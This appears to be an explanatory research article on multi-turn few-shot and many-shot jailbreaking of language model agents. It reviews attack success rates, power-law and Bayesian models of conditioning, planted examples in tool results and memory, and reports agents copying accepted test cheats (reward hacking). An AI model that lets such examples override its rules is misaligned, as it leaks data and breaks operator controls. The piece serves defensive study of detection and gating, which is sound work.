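# Detecting few-shot conditioning attacks built up over several turns against language model agents

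## How examples in a conversation change what a model does

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. An agent is such a model working over many steps, with tools that let it send email, edit files or query a database. If a text contains several examples of a behaviour, the model tends to continue that behaviour. This tendency is a large part of what makes the model useful, but attackers can exploit it. In a conditioning attack, someone fills the conversation with examples of a rule being broken so that the agent will continue the pattern. The attacker doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and only needs to be able to put text where the model will read it. The attack is hardest to notice when the examples arrive a few at a time over several turns, because each message can look harmless by itself.

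### Context and role markers

A model's context is all the text it reads before it produces its next output, including the operator's instructions, earlier turns, tool results and retrieved records. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines it the same way, but in terms of tokens, the word fragments that models process.

The model receives all of this as one continuous stream, divided by role markers. These are special pieces of text that assign each passage to the system (the operator's standing instructions), the user, the assistant (the model itself) or a tool. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the markers as carrying privilege. System text outranks user text, and the model should use tool output as information but never take orders from it. An assistant marker identifies text as the model's own earlier output, which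 the model should trust and continue.

Training gives the markers this meaning. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) explains that the assistant passages in training data usually show a model behaving within its limits, while user and tool passages may contain anything, including rude or harmful requests. An example of bad behaviour under an assistant marker is therefore unusual input for a model and has a strong effect on it.

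### Learning from examples

Given the prompt "sea: mer, bread: pain, dog:", a capable model will answer "chien". The two completed pairs are enough for it to translate into French without being told to. This is in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task or behaviour from examples in the context with no change to the model's weights. Each example is called a shot and is usually a request paired with a response. A zero-shot prompt has no examples, a one-shot prompt has one, and a few-shot prompt has several, which provide "a pattern that maps some inputs to the corresponding outputs" (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025).

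*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) writes an n-shot prompt as (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), xₙ₊₁, where every answer yᵢ equals g(xᵢ) for some rule g, and the model has to supply g(xₙ₊₁). The prompt doesn't contain the rule, so the model has to infer it from the pairs. The rule can be harmless, such as "translate into French", but it can also be "comply with whatever the request asks".

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, placed a few examples of harmful requests and compliant answers before a final harmful request. This attack succeeded 81% of the time against GPT-4, then a leading model, on a standard collection of harmful requests. The examples did not have to concern the same topic as the final request, so the model picked up a general readiness to comply. Examples of refusals had the opposite effect, cutting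 the success rate of a different attack on Llama-2 from 21% to zero.

Their explanation treats the model's output as a blend of two distributions, one harmful and one safe, with weight λ on the harmful one. Safety training makes λ small. Each harmful example is more probable under the harmful distribution than under the safe one, by a factor of at least e^Δ, and so shifts the blend towards harm. To bring the risk within ε of the purely harmful distribution, it is enough to have k examples, where

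k ≥ (1/Δ)(ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε)).

The logarithm on λ is bad news for defenders. Take Δ = 2 and ε = 0.1, values chosen only for illustration. If λ is one in a thousand, five examples suffice. If training pushes λ down to one in a million, nine do. The derivation assumes that examples change only the blend and leave both distributions as they were, which real models need not respect, so the formula is better read as a reason why a handful of examples can matter than as a forecast. (With hundreds of examples the effect grows further.)

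In at least one newer model, the effect of harmful advice depends on how it is presented. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models eight pieces of reckless financial or sporting advice, with the same wording, either as answers in a series of prompts and responses or as documents to consult. They then asked 64 questions, many of them unrelated to the advice. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the documents produced almost no misaligned replies, while the series of answers raised the share by 30.0 percentage points for finance and 31.6 for sport. When the prompt asked the model to continue the documents' style, the share of misaligned replies rose from 0% to 68% with the financial documents but stayed at 0% with safe documents.

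So bad text in the context affects a model only if the model treats it as behaviour to continue. Some models did not treat it that way. Liu and colleagues found no gap in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5.

### Three routes into the context

The simplest way to supply examples is to paste a fake dialogue, including invented assistant replies, into one message. In principle a model could always recognise the forgery, because the software that assembles the context inserts the genuine role markers as special tokens, while a user who types something similar produces only ordinary text. But *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that current models also use writing style and layout to work out who said what, and that these cues can mislead them. A pasted dialogue is the easiest route for the operator to inspect, since the whole pattern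 is in a single user message.

In a longer conversation, the attacker doesn't need to forge examples, because the model's own replies become examples. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) documented this in ordinary work with no attacker, in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*. They measured attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. Tokens in a new reply drew disproportionately on tokens near the same position in earlier replies. Total attention to earlier replies grew as the context got longer, while attention to the user's input stayed roughly level. The copying seems to have hurt performance. Across eight test environments, the model Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 points with its full history and 64.9 with only the recent rounds.

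In an attack built up over several turns, the assistant markers are genuine, so there are no forged ones to remove. The operator's software can read each user message as it arrives, but a stateless detector, which evaluates each message alone, may flag none of them. A stateful detector, which keeps information from earlier turns, may be able to detect the pattern if it receives the agent's replies as well as the user's messages.

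Examples can also reach an agent through tool results and stored records, such as an email it opens, a log of finished jobs or a database entry. Models differ in how readily they follow these examples. When Liu and colleagues placed harmful answers in tool output and asked the model to continue the pattern, Gemini followed them about as readily as it followed answers presented as its own earlier replies. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned replies 35.2% of the time after harmful financial advice in assistant turns, and less than 2% of the time after the same advice in tool output. Agents that save their past work and reuse it as examples can carry harmful examples from one session to the next.

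Whether an operator can see planted examples depends on where the checks run. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process*, a guide to its guardrail software, describes separate checks for user input, retrieved text, and the inputs and outputs of tools. In OpenAI's developer guide, *Guardrails and human review*, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, and tool checks run only on the tools to which a developer attached them. An operator who checks only user messages leaves tool results and stored records unmonitored. Cleaning software can also have this gap. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) found 67 distinct configurations of the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, among the 400 most-downloaded chat models on the sharing site Hugging Face. In 33 of those configurations, the standard cleaning step left the markers for tool output intact.

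### An invented case: the office agent

A hypothetical office agent can look up client records and email them. Its instructions require a manager's approval before any record leaves the company. Over six turns, a user shows it past cases in which a colleague sent a record out without that approval, and praises each case as correct. The agent acknowledges each one. In the seventh turn, the user asks it to handle a real record.

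This made-up case shows why these attacks are hard to detect. No message contains a forged marker. The first six messages ask for nothing improper, and the seventh could pass for routine office work. The pattern appears only across turns, in the combination of the user's cases and the agent's own agreeable replies.

The closest evidence comes from programming. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents problems with a faulty test that only a forbidden trick could pass, along with a shared record of teammates' submissions. Without an accepted cheat in that record, 9% of gpt-4.1 agents and 17% of gpt-5.6-terra agents cheated. One cheat marked "accepted" raised those shares to 86% and 58%, and three raised them to 94% and 68%. In a test on another model, gpt-5.6-luna, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, but only 68% did so when the record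 also noted that an audit had later overturned its acceptance. In the office case, the user's praise plays the same role as the "accepted" label.

I would not carry those percentages over to the office agent, however.

Vaid's agents faced a test that no honest solution could pass, and cheating removed that obstacle, whereas the office agent can honestly proceed by asking a manager. Models also differ. Claude Opus 5.5 kept to the rule in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The influence was largely confined to the conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem, against 32% of those whose first problem came with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%.

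### Where an input sanitisation layer sits

An input sanitisation layer is software that processes input before the model reads it. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* places its input checks at the same point. The layer can alter the text, for instance by removing forged markers or masking private data. It can also block the text, or flag the conversation, which lets the text through but alerts a person or switches on stricter rules. In the office case, there is little to alter short of deleting the six cases, so the practical choice is between flagging and blocking.

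Timing matters more for an agent than for a chatbot. A check can still withhold a chatbot's bad reply, but an agent's output may be an action. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) points out that one irreversible mistake can undo hours of correct work, and that later reasoning can't repair it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly: a full record of that state, the authority to write it back, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. An emailed client record fails the last condition immediately, and a backup can't fix that. The paper puts 115 of 536 agent tools in its least reversible class, although these are draft labels, not measured rates of harm.

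A check can also come too late because of how it is set up. According to OpenAI's guide, developers can run an input check either before the agent starts or in parallel with it. Running it in parallel saves time, but the agent may have begun work before the check flags the input. For an agent that can send email, running the check first is worth the delay.

For a rule as clear as the one in the office case, having software refuse to send a record until a manager approves is a better defence than examining the input. The software can block the action however thoroughly the conversation has conditioned the model. *ToolSafe* (2026) generalises the idea by judging each proposed tool call against the history so far, before the call runs. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) likewise argues that control over the next action must draw on evidence from the whole interaction.

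However, these gates can interrupt harmless work. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay of 1,209 harmless agent runs, their approval gate would have requested permission 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. Kang and colleagues' gate, which blocks actions when it finds no way to reverse them, improved average task scores in only eight of eighteen combinations of model and domain. People who face constant requests for approval may start to grant them without checking. A detector on the input can limit the strictest treatment to conversations that look like attacks. It also offers some protection where no one has written the rule precisely enough for software to enforce.

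### Measuring attacks and detectors

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce the unsafe behaviour, and it needs a baseline. Edelman and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.4 would carry out malicious tasks when a tool result impersonated the user. It did so 47.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% when the user gave the same instructions directly, so the impersonation worked almost as well as a real user message.

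A detector's catch rate, also called recall, is the share of attacks it flags. Its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless conversations it flags. Most detectors produce a score and flag everything above a threshold, so lowering the threshold raises both rates.

Because attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can overwhelm an operator with false alarms. If 20 of 10,000 conversations are attacks, a detector that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of harmless conversations will flag 18 attacks and about 200 harmless conversations, so about eleven in twelve alarms will be false.

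AUROC summarises a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless conversation, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Two detectors with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of attacks at the low false-alarm rates an operator could tolerate, so AUROC is most useful when reported with the catch rate at a stated false-alarm rate.

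None of these measures reflects when a detector raises the alarm. If it flags the office conversation only after the seventh turn, an evaluation of whole conversations still counts that as a detection, even though the client's record has already left the company.

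## Many-shot jailbreaking: what more examples do

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safety training should prevent. A model's context window is the most text it can read at once. At the start of 2023, a typical window held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. By April 2024, some held a million tokens, according to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024). Attackers could now fit hundreds of examples in a prompt instead of a dozen or so, and researchers could measure what the extra examples did.

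### From twenty shots to 256

Wei and colleagues had already found that the success rate rises steeply with more examples within short context windows. Against GPT-4, their attack succeeded 0% of the time with one shot, 1% with five, 46% with ten, 79% with fifteen and 81% with 20. The rate rose sooner against Vicuna, a small open model, reaching 45% with five shots and 87% with ten. The researchers also placed two refusals ahead of the harmful examples in Vicuna's context to try to counteract them. This cut the success rate from 8% to 1% when there was one harmful example, but only from 87% to 56% when there were ten.

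*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024), the research paper behind Anthropic's summary, tested attacks with up to 256 examples. Each attack was a fake dialogue in which an assistant complied with a series of harmful requests, followed by the request the attacker wanted answered. The attacker sent the whole dialogue to the model as a single message. The plain version of the attack needed API access, because apps such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai gave users no way to insert an invented history.

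The team tested whether models would comply with dangerous requests, give malevolent answers to yes/no personality questions, and insult a user who had asked something innocent. Most experiments used Claude 2.0, but the team also put the personality questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B.

The simpler of the study's two measures is the share of replies that are harmful. For the dangerous requests, Claude 2.0 classified the replies using a dozen hand-labelled replies as a guide, and it agreed with human labels about 98% of the time on a test set of 2,000. The table gives the percentage of Claude 2.0's own replies that were harmful in each category of dangerous request.

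| Shots | Violence or hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

This model would have passed a safety test that stopped at eight shots. The rates were still rising at 205 shots, where the prompts were nearly 70,000 tokens long. Anil and colleagues report that the attack on Claude 2.0 did not work with five shots but worked consistently with 256. On the personality questions, all five models gave the malevolent answer almost every time when the prompt contained more than about 128 examples.

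Insults took far fewer examples. About eight made Claude 2.0 rude more than half the time, and 256 raised that rate above 90%. The number of examples an attacker needs therefore depends heavily on the behaviour. Developers train models much harder against helping with weapons than against skipping one company's approval step. The six cases shown to the office agent may therefore have more in common with the insults than with the dangerous requests, though nobody has measured that.

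A separate part of the team repeated the attack with its own code on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. With 128 shots, it succeeded 31% of the time against Claude 2.0, compared with 2% for the best earlier attack in HarmBench's published results. Combining the examples with other jailbreaks raised the success rate to around 40%.

### The power law

Counting harmful replies is a poor way to study rare events. If the chance of a harmful reply rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, a few hundred samples will probably contain none in either case. The study's other measure avoids this problem by using the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful reply, whether or not the model ever produces it.

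The negative log-likelihood is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, in units called nats. Zero nats means certainty, and each extra nat divides the probability by about 2.7. Lower values therefore mean a more effective attack. Averaged over many requests, the measure followed a simple law:

average negative log-likelihood = C·n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of shots. C sets the starting height and equals the value after a single shot when K is zero. The exponent α sets how fast the value falls as examples accumulate. K is a floor that the value cannot fall below, however many examples are added. When K is zero, the law is a straight line on log-log axes, with an intercept that depends on C and a downward slope of α.

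Suppose, for illustration, that K = 0, C = 10 and α = 0.5. Four shots give 10/√4 = 5 nats, or a probability of 0.7%. Sixteen shots give 2.5 nats, or 8%, and 64 give 1.25 nats, or 29%. These probabilities are geometric means, because the law averages logarithms.

Suppose that safety training doubles C to 20. Reaching 1.25 nats then takes 256 shots instead of 64, four times as many. That gain lasts only until context windows grow fourfold. Halving α to 0.25 with C still at 10 would raise the requirement to 4,096 shots, and an α of zero would make extra examples useless. Raising K would also help permanently, since with K at 3 the typical probability could never pass 5%, however long the prompt.

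The formula that Wei and colleagues derived predicts a smaller benefit to defenders from training. In the earlier example, training that doubled the negative log-likelihood of the weight on harmful behaviour less than doubled the number of examples needed. The two formulas rest on different assumptions, and the one fitted to measurements deserves more trust here than Wei and colleagues' formula, which is derived from an idealised blend of two distributions.

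The law is harder to interpret for long replies. Anil and colleagues summed the negative log-likelihood over every token of a reply, so a long answer can score hundreds of nats. Its exact wording is then extremely unlikely, even when the model would readily give the same help in other words. The percentages in the illustration therefore make sense only for very short replies, such as a yes or no. For longer ones, the law describes how fast examples push the model towards harm, but estimating the share of harmful replies requires sampling.

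The formula also gives an infinite value at zero shots. An appendix to the paper includes a variant, C(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K, which stays finite at zero and fits small numbers of examples better. Those small numbers matter most for an attack that adds one example per turn. The constant n_c is roughly the number of examples at which the decline begins.

### Larger models and varied examples

Anil and colleagues attacked Claude 2.0 models of several sizes and found larger exponents in the larger models, which learned faster from the examples and needed fewer of them to reach a given chance of a harmful response. If that held generally, the most capable models would be the easiest to condition, unless their safety training improved at least as quickly.

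The evidence on size is mixed, though, even within the paper. On two harmless benchmarks, covering factual questions and school mathematics, results from an older family of models fit a formula in which all sizes share the same exponent and larger models only start out better. The formula did not fit the results on the personality questions. Size clearly helps a model learn from examples, but whether it does so by steepening the slope seems to depend on the task.

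Varied examples help an attacker who has no examples of the exact behaviour they want. The team asked Claude 2.0 for help with deception after showing it examples from other categories. Examples from discrimination alone failed, but examples from every category except deception worked as well as a set that included it. For most of the other categories, leaving out the target topic weakened the attack, though success still rose steadily with the number of shots. The model seems to learn a general habit of complying from a varied set, but only how to answer one kind of question from a narrow one.

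Later results make that less clear-cut. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that examples on a single topic did about as well as mixed ones against Llama and Qwen models. They suggest that the source of the examples may explain the disagreement, since they took theirs from public datasets while Anil's team had a model without safety training write new ones. Liu and colleagues also saw the effect of examples on one subject spread to unrelated questions on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

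By contrast, *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) supports the view that variety matters in attacks on models that handle images as well as text. Its formula predicts the success rate from the number of harmful examples, their share of all the examples, the number of harmful categories they cover and the strength of the attack. The predicted rate follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. Once fitted to some of the measurements, the formula accurately predicted success in held-back settings.

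The failure of narrow examples on Claude 2.0 should give an operator little comfort. The office agent's six cases and the final request are all on the same topic, so the examples don't have to transfer to a new one.

### Why harmless learning makes a cure hard

Anil and colleagues found the same pattern on harmless tasks. As they gave the base model behind Claude 2.0 more examples from six ordinary benchmarks, including trivia, logic and common-sense questions, the negative log-likelihood of the expected answers fell along power laws.

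The team used a toy model to show how such a law might arise. In this model, a network condenses each example into a vector (a list of numbers), one attention component averages the vectors, and later layers use the average to answer the final question. If the examples are random draws, the average approaches a fixed value as the number of examples n grows, with a random error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Errors in opposite directions cancel, leaving only the effect of the squared error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The expected success rate therefore approaches its limit along a power law with an exponent of 1.

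This calculation is the same whether the examples show translation or lawbreaking. The team left open whether real models work this way, and similar curves don't prove a shared mechanism. But if the same mechanism produces both the attack and useful in-context learning, a developer who weakens it to stop the attack also weakens the learning. A good defense would have to flatten the curve only for harmful patterns.

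Some models would lose more than others if they were given fewer harmless examples. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) reports that going from 8 to 512 such examples improved GPT-5-mini's accuracy by about 4.7% and o3-mini's by only about 1.8%, with o3-mini getting worse between 64 and 512. A model the researchers trained specifically to learn from many examples gained more than 15%. Training can evidently increase how much a model gains from extra examples, though these tests don't show whether it can reduce that gain.

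### What safety training changed

Anil and colleagues then tested whether safety training could stop the attack. They measured the law at successive points during ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good replies, and during reinforcement learning, in which it earns rewards for them. Both made a harmful reply less likely at the start by raising the intercept, but neither reduced the exponent, so additional examples weakened the model's resistance as fast as before.

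Training the model specifically against the attack worked little better. The team fine-tuned it on prompts of one to ten examples, covering every combination of harmful and harmless requests and answers, and paired each prompt with a harmless final reply. When they tested the model on up to 30 shots, the intercept had again risen and the exponent had barely changed.

After the same fine-tuning, examples of good behaviour no longer made good replies more likely, because the model already gave them by default. Examples of bad behaviour still influenced it as strongly as before, so the training had changed the model's default behaviour but not how readily it learned bad behaviour from examples.

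Targeted reinforcement learning on a smaller version of Claude 2.0 also raised only the intercept. Replacing up to half of the training prompts with attacks made no qualitative difference. Neither kind of training shifted K noticeably.

A higher intercept may be enough protection for a product with a short context window. It protects less if the attacker can add a second jailbreak that lowers the intercept again, as some combinations in the study did. Anthropic concluded that fine-tuning had "merely delayed" the jailbreak. Changing the role markers also moved the intercept but not the slope. Warning text around the prompt cut the attack's success much more sharply than refusal examples did. The team did not rule out that a different kind of training could lower the exponent or raise K.

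### Newer models

Developers have since replaced all of the models in these measurements and have had time to respond to the attack. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta describes fine-tuning its models on safe replies that follow unsafe examples, and says this effectively neutralised even 256-shot attacks.

Ackerman and Panickssery found the same power law in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the small models in its family, which was highly susceptible at 48 shots. They also found that further fine-tuning on attacks flattened the slope, often to nothing. This contradicts the earlier result from Anil's team, although Panickssery worked on both papers. The range of examples in training may explain the difference. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on prompts of up to 65 shots and tested on no more than 48, whereas Anil's team trained on up to ten and tested on 30. A model may resist attacks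 of the lengths it was trained on but still weaken against longer ones. For one dataset, Ackerman and Panickssery projected that their fine-tuned model would begin to fail at roughly 256 shots, about four times as many as its context window could hold.

More examples don't always help the attacker. *PANDAS* (2025), a study of five open models released after the Anthropic work, found that the attack's success rate sometimes fell as the number of examples increased. Its explanation is that developers may have trained against attacks with particular numbers of examples. On Llama-3.1-8B, a strengthened version of the attack with 64 examples still succeeded more than 60% of the time on all three datasets.

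Kim and colleagues go further and question whether the examples cause the attack to succeed at all. They filled contexts of up to 128,000 tokens with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples to separate the effect of the number of examples from that of the text's length. Success varied with length, peaking at 512 to 1,024 tokens, then falling, and rising again near the maximum. On Llama models, harmless examples worked as well as harmful ones or better, and even meaningless filler could match the harmful examples.

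Detectors still have reason to look for harmful examples despite these results, because most of the experiments also included an instruction that encouraged the model to misbehave. With a safe instruction, the models resisted until the context was nearly full. Long text may therefore have weakened their resistance to a bad instruction, which is a different effect from learning by example. Length also can't explain the results on Claude 2.0, where examples about discrimination filled the context just as well but did not get the model to help with deception. In Kim and colleagues' own test of Llama-3.1-8B before instruction training, harmful examples raised the success rate and harmless ones did not, as expected.

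Public measurements of how attack success changes with the number of shots seem to be lacking for the leading closed models of 2026. The closest evidence comes from broader tests. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) searched for universal jailbreaks, defined as those that succeed more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. It found many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Liu and colleagues' test with eight examples divided the developers in the same way. Neither result shows how several hundred examples would affect the models that resisted these attacks.

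## Predicting the point at which examples take over

The power law describes how a model's resistance falls as examples accumulate, but an operator also needs to know when the model is likely to switch behaviour. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) derives an equation for that point. It describes a language model as holding a belief about which persona is speaking in the assistant's turns, either the usual assistant or the character that the examples portray. Each shot is evidence for one or the other.

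"Belief" here means a probability that accounts for the model's outputs. The equation doesn't require the model to have beliefs in the human sense. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives some independent grounds for thinking in terms of personas. On its account, a model learns to imitate many characters from its initial training text, and later training makes a helpful assistant the default. The paper cites experiments in which examples of a trait in the context shifted the model's internal representation of that trait. Marks, Lindsey and Olah are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the account explains.

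### Examples as evidence

Call the persona in the examples c, and call the alternative, any other way of answering, c′. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each one after the model has read a context x. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the posterior odds:

p(c|x) / p(c′|x) = [p(c) / p(c′)] × [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

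The prior odds describe the model before it has read any examples, and safety training makes them very low for a harmful persona. The likelihood ratio compares how well c and c′ explain the examples. Log odds of L correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−L)), so log odds of zero correspond to 50%.

If every example carried equal weight, the evidence would grow in proportion to the number of shots, N. Bigelow and colleagues assume diminishing returns instead, to match the power law. Suppose the nth example contributes A/n^α, with α between 0 and 1. The contributions of N examples then add up to roughly A·N^(1−α)/(1−α). With γ standing for A/(1−α) and b for the log prior odds, this gives

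log posterior odds = b + γN^(1−α)

The paper's full equation has one more term, a·m, for activation steering. In steering, researchers add a fixed vector to the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents what it has read so far. The strength of the push is m, and a converts it into log odds. Someone who can only send text to a model can't steer it this way. For the researchers, though, steering was a means of moving the starting point at will, to check whether the switch moved as predicted. The switch comes where the log odds reach zero, at

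N* = [−(am + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

### A worked example

With the invented constants b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, and no steering, the log odds are −6 + √N. The table also shows the case where earlier context has already moved the starting point to −4.

| Shots | Log odds from −6 | Chance of the unsafe answer | Log odds from −4 | Chance of the unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% | −4 | 2% |
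| 4 | −4 | 2% | −2 | 12% |
| 9 | −3 | 5% | −1 | 27% |
| 16 | −2 | 12% | 0 | 50% |
| 36 | 0 | 50% | 2 | 88% |
| 64 | 2 | 88% | 4 | 98% |

The evidence grows smoothly and at a slowing rate, but the probability of an unsafe answer follows an S-curve. Raising the log odds from −6 to −5 adds less than half a percentage point to that probability, while raising them from 0 to 1 adds 23 points. The curve flattens again near the end because the probability is already close to 100%.

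How sudden this looks depends partly on the chart's scale. Going from 12% to 88% takes a fourfold increase in shots, from 16 to 64, which looks abrupt on a logarithmic axis and fairly gradual on a linear one.

The starting point strongly affects when examples take over. Before any examples, the two conversations in the table differ by less than two percentage points, a gap few tests would detect, but the second reaches 50% after 16 shots instead of 36. Bigelow and colleagues moved the starting point by steering, so the claim that earlier conversation can do the same is an inference. It follows naturally from the theory, since earlier text is also evidence.

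Safety training pushes the starting point the other way. With these constants, training that doubled the initial gap from −6 to −12 would delay the switch from 36 shots to 144. If every shot carried equal weight, as in the formula from Wei and colleagues, the same training would only double the number of shots needed for the switch.

### How well the equation fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation on five sets of 1,000 yes/no questions. The sets portray psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the view that life has no meaning. Each question asks whether the model would make a given statement. "Yes" matches the persona for half of the statements, so a model can't score well just by learning to agree.

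The team placed between 0 and 128 answered questions in the context, written as a chat, and measured the probability of the answer that fits the persona. They repeated this with 100 random sequences at each of 25 context lengths, and at many steering strengths. They then fitted the four constants a, b, γ and α to the averages for each combination of model and question set.

On Llama-3.1-8B, predictions for held-out data correlated with the measured probabilities at 0.98, averaged over the five sets. The correlation for the predicted switching points was 0.97. The correlations for probabilities were similar on two other small models, at 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B, but the correlation for Qwen's switching points was lower, at 0.91.

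These results are strong, but they do not show that an operator could forecast the rest of a conversation from the first few shots. The fit used complete curves, up to 128 shots, at some steering strengths and was tested on others. It was also based on averages, and a single conversation may switch well before or after the average one.

The equation also holds outside the main set-up. On Llama-3.1-70B the correlation was again 0.98, but the model began to match the persona after only a few examples. Anil and colleagues also saw faster learning in larger models, so results from small models may overstate how many examples a large one needs. In another test, the model had to learn scrambled labels for the sentiment of financial news, with three possible labels instead of two. The correlation was 0.96, though learning took many more shots. The correlation was weaker, at 0.87, for traits that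 models already tend to express, such as an interest in science.

Very strong steering broke the pattern and drove the answers towards chance. On another small model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. We can infer little about text-only attacks from either failure, but both are evidence against the claim that a single number captures the model's belief.

A more serious limit for this topic is that the dialogues were prepared in advance and every example in them pointed the same way. A real conversation mixes harmful turns with harmless ones, and an agent's answer is rarely a yes or a no. (The underlying idea does extend beyond two options: *Stories in Space* (2026) treats a model's belief while reading a story as a path through a space of six emotions.)

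*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* fills part of this gap because it measures the share of full replies that a judge rates harmful. In its text attacks on GPT-5.4, that share rose from 10.8% with no examples to 29.2% with four, 35.7% with eight and 46.9% with twelve. In log odds, the first four examples added about 1.2 and the next eight together added only about 0.8, which looks like diminishing returns. The share rose without an initial flat stretch, as one would expect from a model that started at 11% rather than a fraction of a percent.

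In the same study, eight text examples produced harmful replies from Qwen3-VL-8B 47.1% of the time when spread over separate turns and 53.1% when given together, so spreading them out weakened the attack only slightly. On GPT-5.4, four harmful examples accompanied by four harmless ones succeeded 28.6% of the time, almost the same as four harmful ones alone. If the examples simply counted as evidence for and against, the harmless ones should have lowered the rate more.

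### Behaviours that training suppresses and examples restore

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, had already built a law on the same reasoning. It gives the probability of the next example after n examples of one behaviour:

p = [ρ⁺(P⁺)^(Kn+1) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(Kn+1)] / [ρ⁺(P⁺)^(Kn) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(Kn)]

The prior probability of the behaviour is ρ⁺, and ρ⁻ is the prior probability of the alternatives. P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities that each assigns to an example of the behaviour. K measures how efficiently the model learns from each example. Rearranging the terms gives posterior log odds of

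log(ρ⁺/ρ⁻) + K·n·log(P⁺/P⁻)

This is the same sum of prior and evidence, except that the evidence grows in direct proportion to n, which makes the switch more abrupt. Log odds of −6 + N/6 also reach zero at 36 shots, but the chance of an unsafe answer rises from 5% at 18 shots to 88% at 48. In the square-root version, the same rise takes from 9 shots to 64.

A law with a separate term for the prior can help show what safety training changes. Arora and colleagues first studied this in small networks trained from scratch on artificial text. The text came in equal amounts from five random processes, each with its own statistical pattern. They then fine-tuned the networks on one pattern to suppress the other four, and put examples of those four in the context.

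Small amounts of fine-tuning sharply lowered the prior for the suppressed patterns but left what the networks had learned about them largely intact, so examples could bring them back. Larger networks needed more fine-tuning before the prior changed. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, altered more of what the networks had learned and even damaged the pattern it was meant to favour. All the laws fitted less well as this training increased.

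The team saw something similar when they compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction training. Training lowered the prior for unsafe behaviour, but with enough examples the belief in that behaviour still approached certainty. Anil and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about Claude 2.0, where training raised the intercept of the curve but did not change its slope.

However, the fitted constants suggest that training did a little more than that. On harmful requests, the probability that the law approaches after unlimited examples (P⁺) was 0.85 for the base model and 0.39 for the trained one. The researchers measured the probability of a compliant reply's opening words, so part of the drop may reflect a change in phrasing rather than greater safety.

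### Which law to trust

The Bayesian law gave the most accurate forecasts when fitted to only the first 5% of each curve from the artificial text. Its average error on the rest of the curve was 0.049 times the mean probability, compared with 0.062 for the power law. This advantage disappeared when the laws were fitted to the first 10%.

On seven instruction-trained Gemma and Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, most differences between the laws were not statistically significant, so Arora and colleagues don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners. Their results also don't establish how abrupt the switch is, because laws that imply different shapes fit the measurements about equally well.

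Prediction error depended far more on the type of behaviour than on the choice of law. On personality questions with yes/no answers, the Bayesian law's error was at most 0.11 on all seven models. On harmful requests it ranged from 0.19 to 1.2, so for some models the typical error was about as large as the quantity being predicted. The high correlations that Bigelow and colleagues report come from the personality questions.

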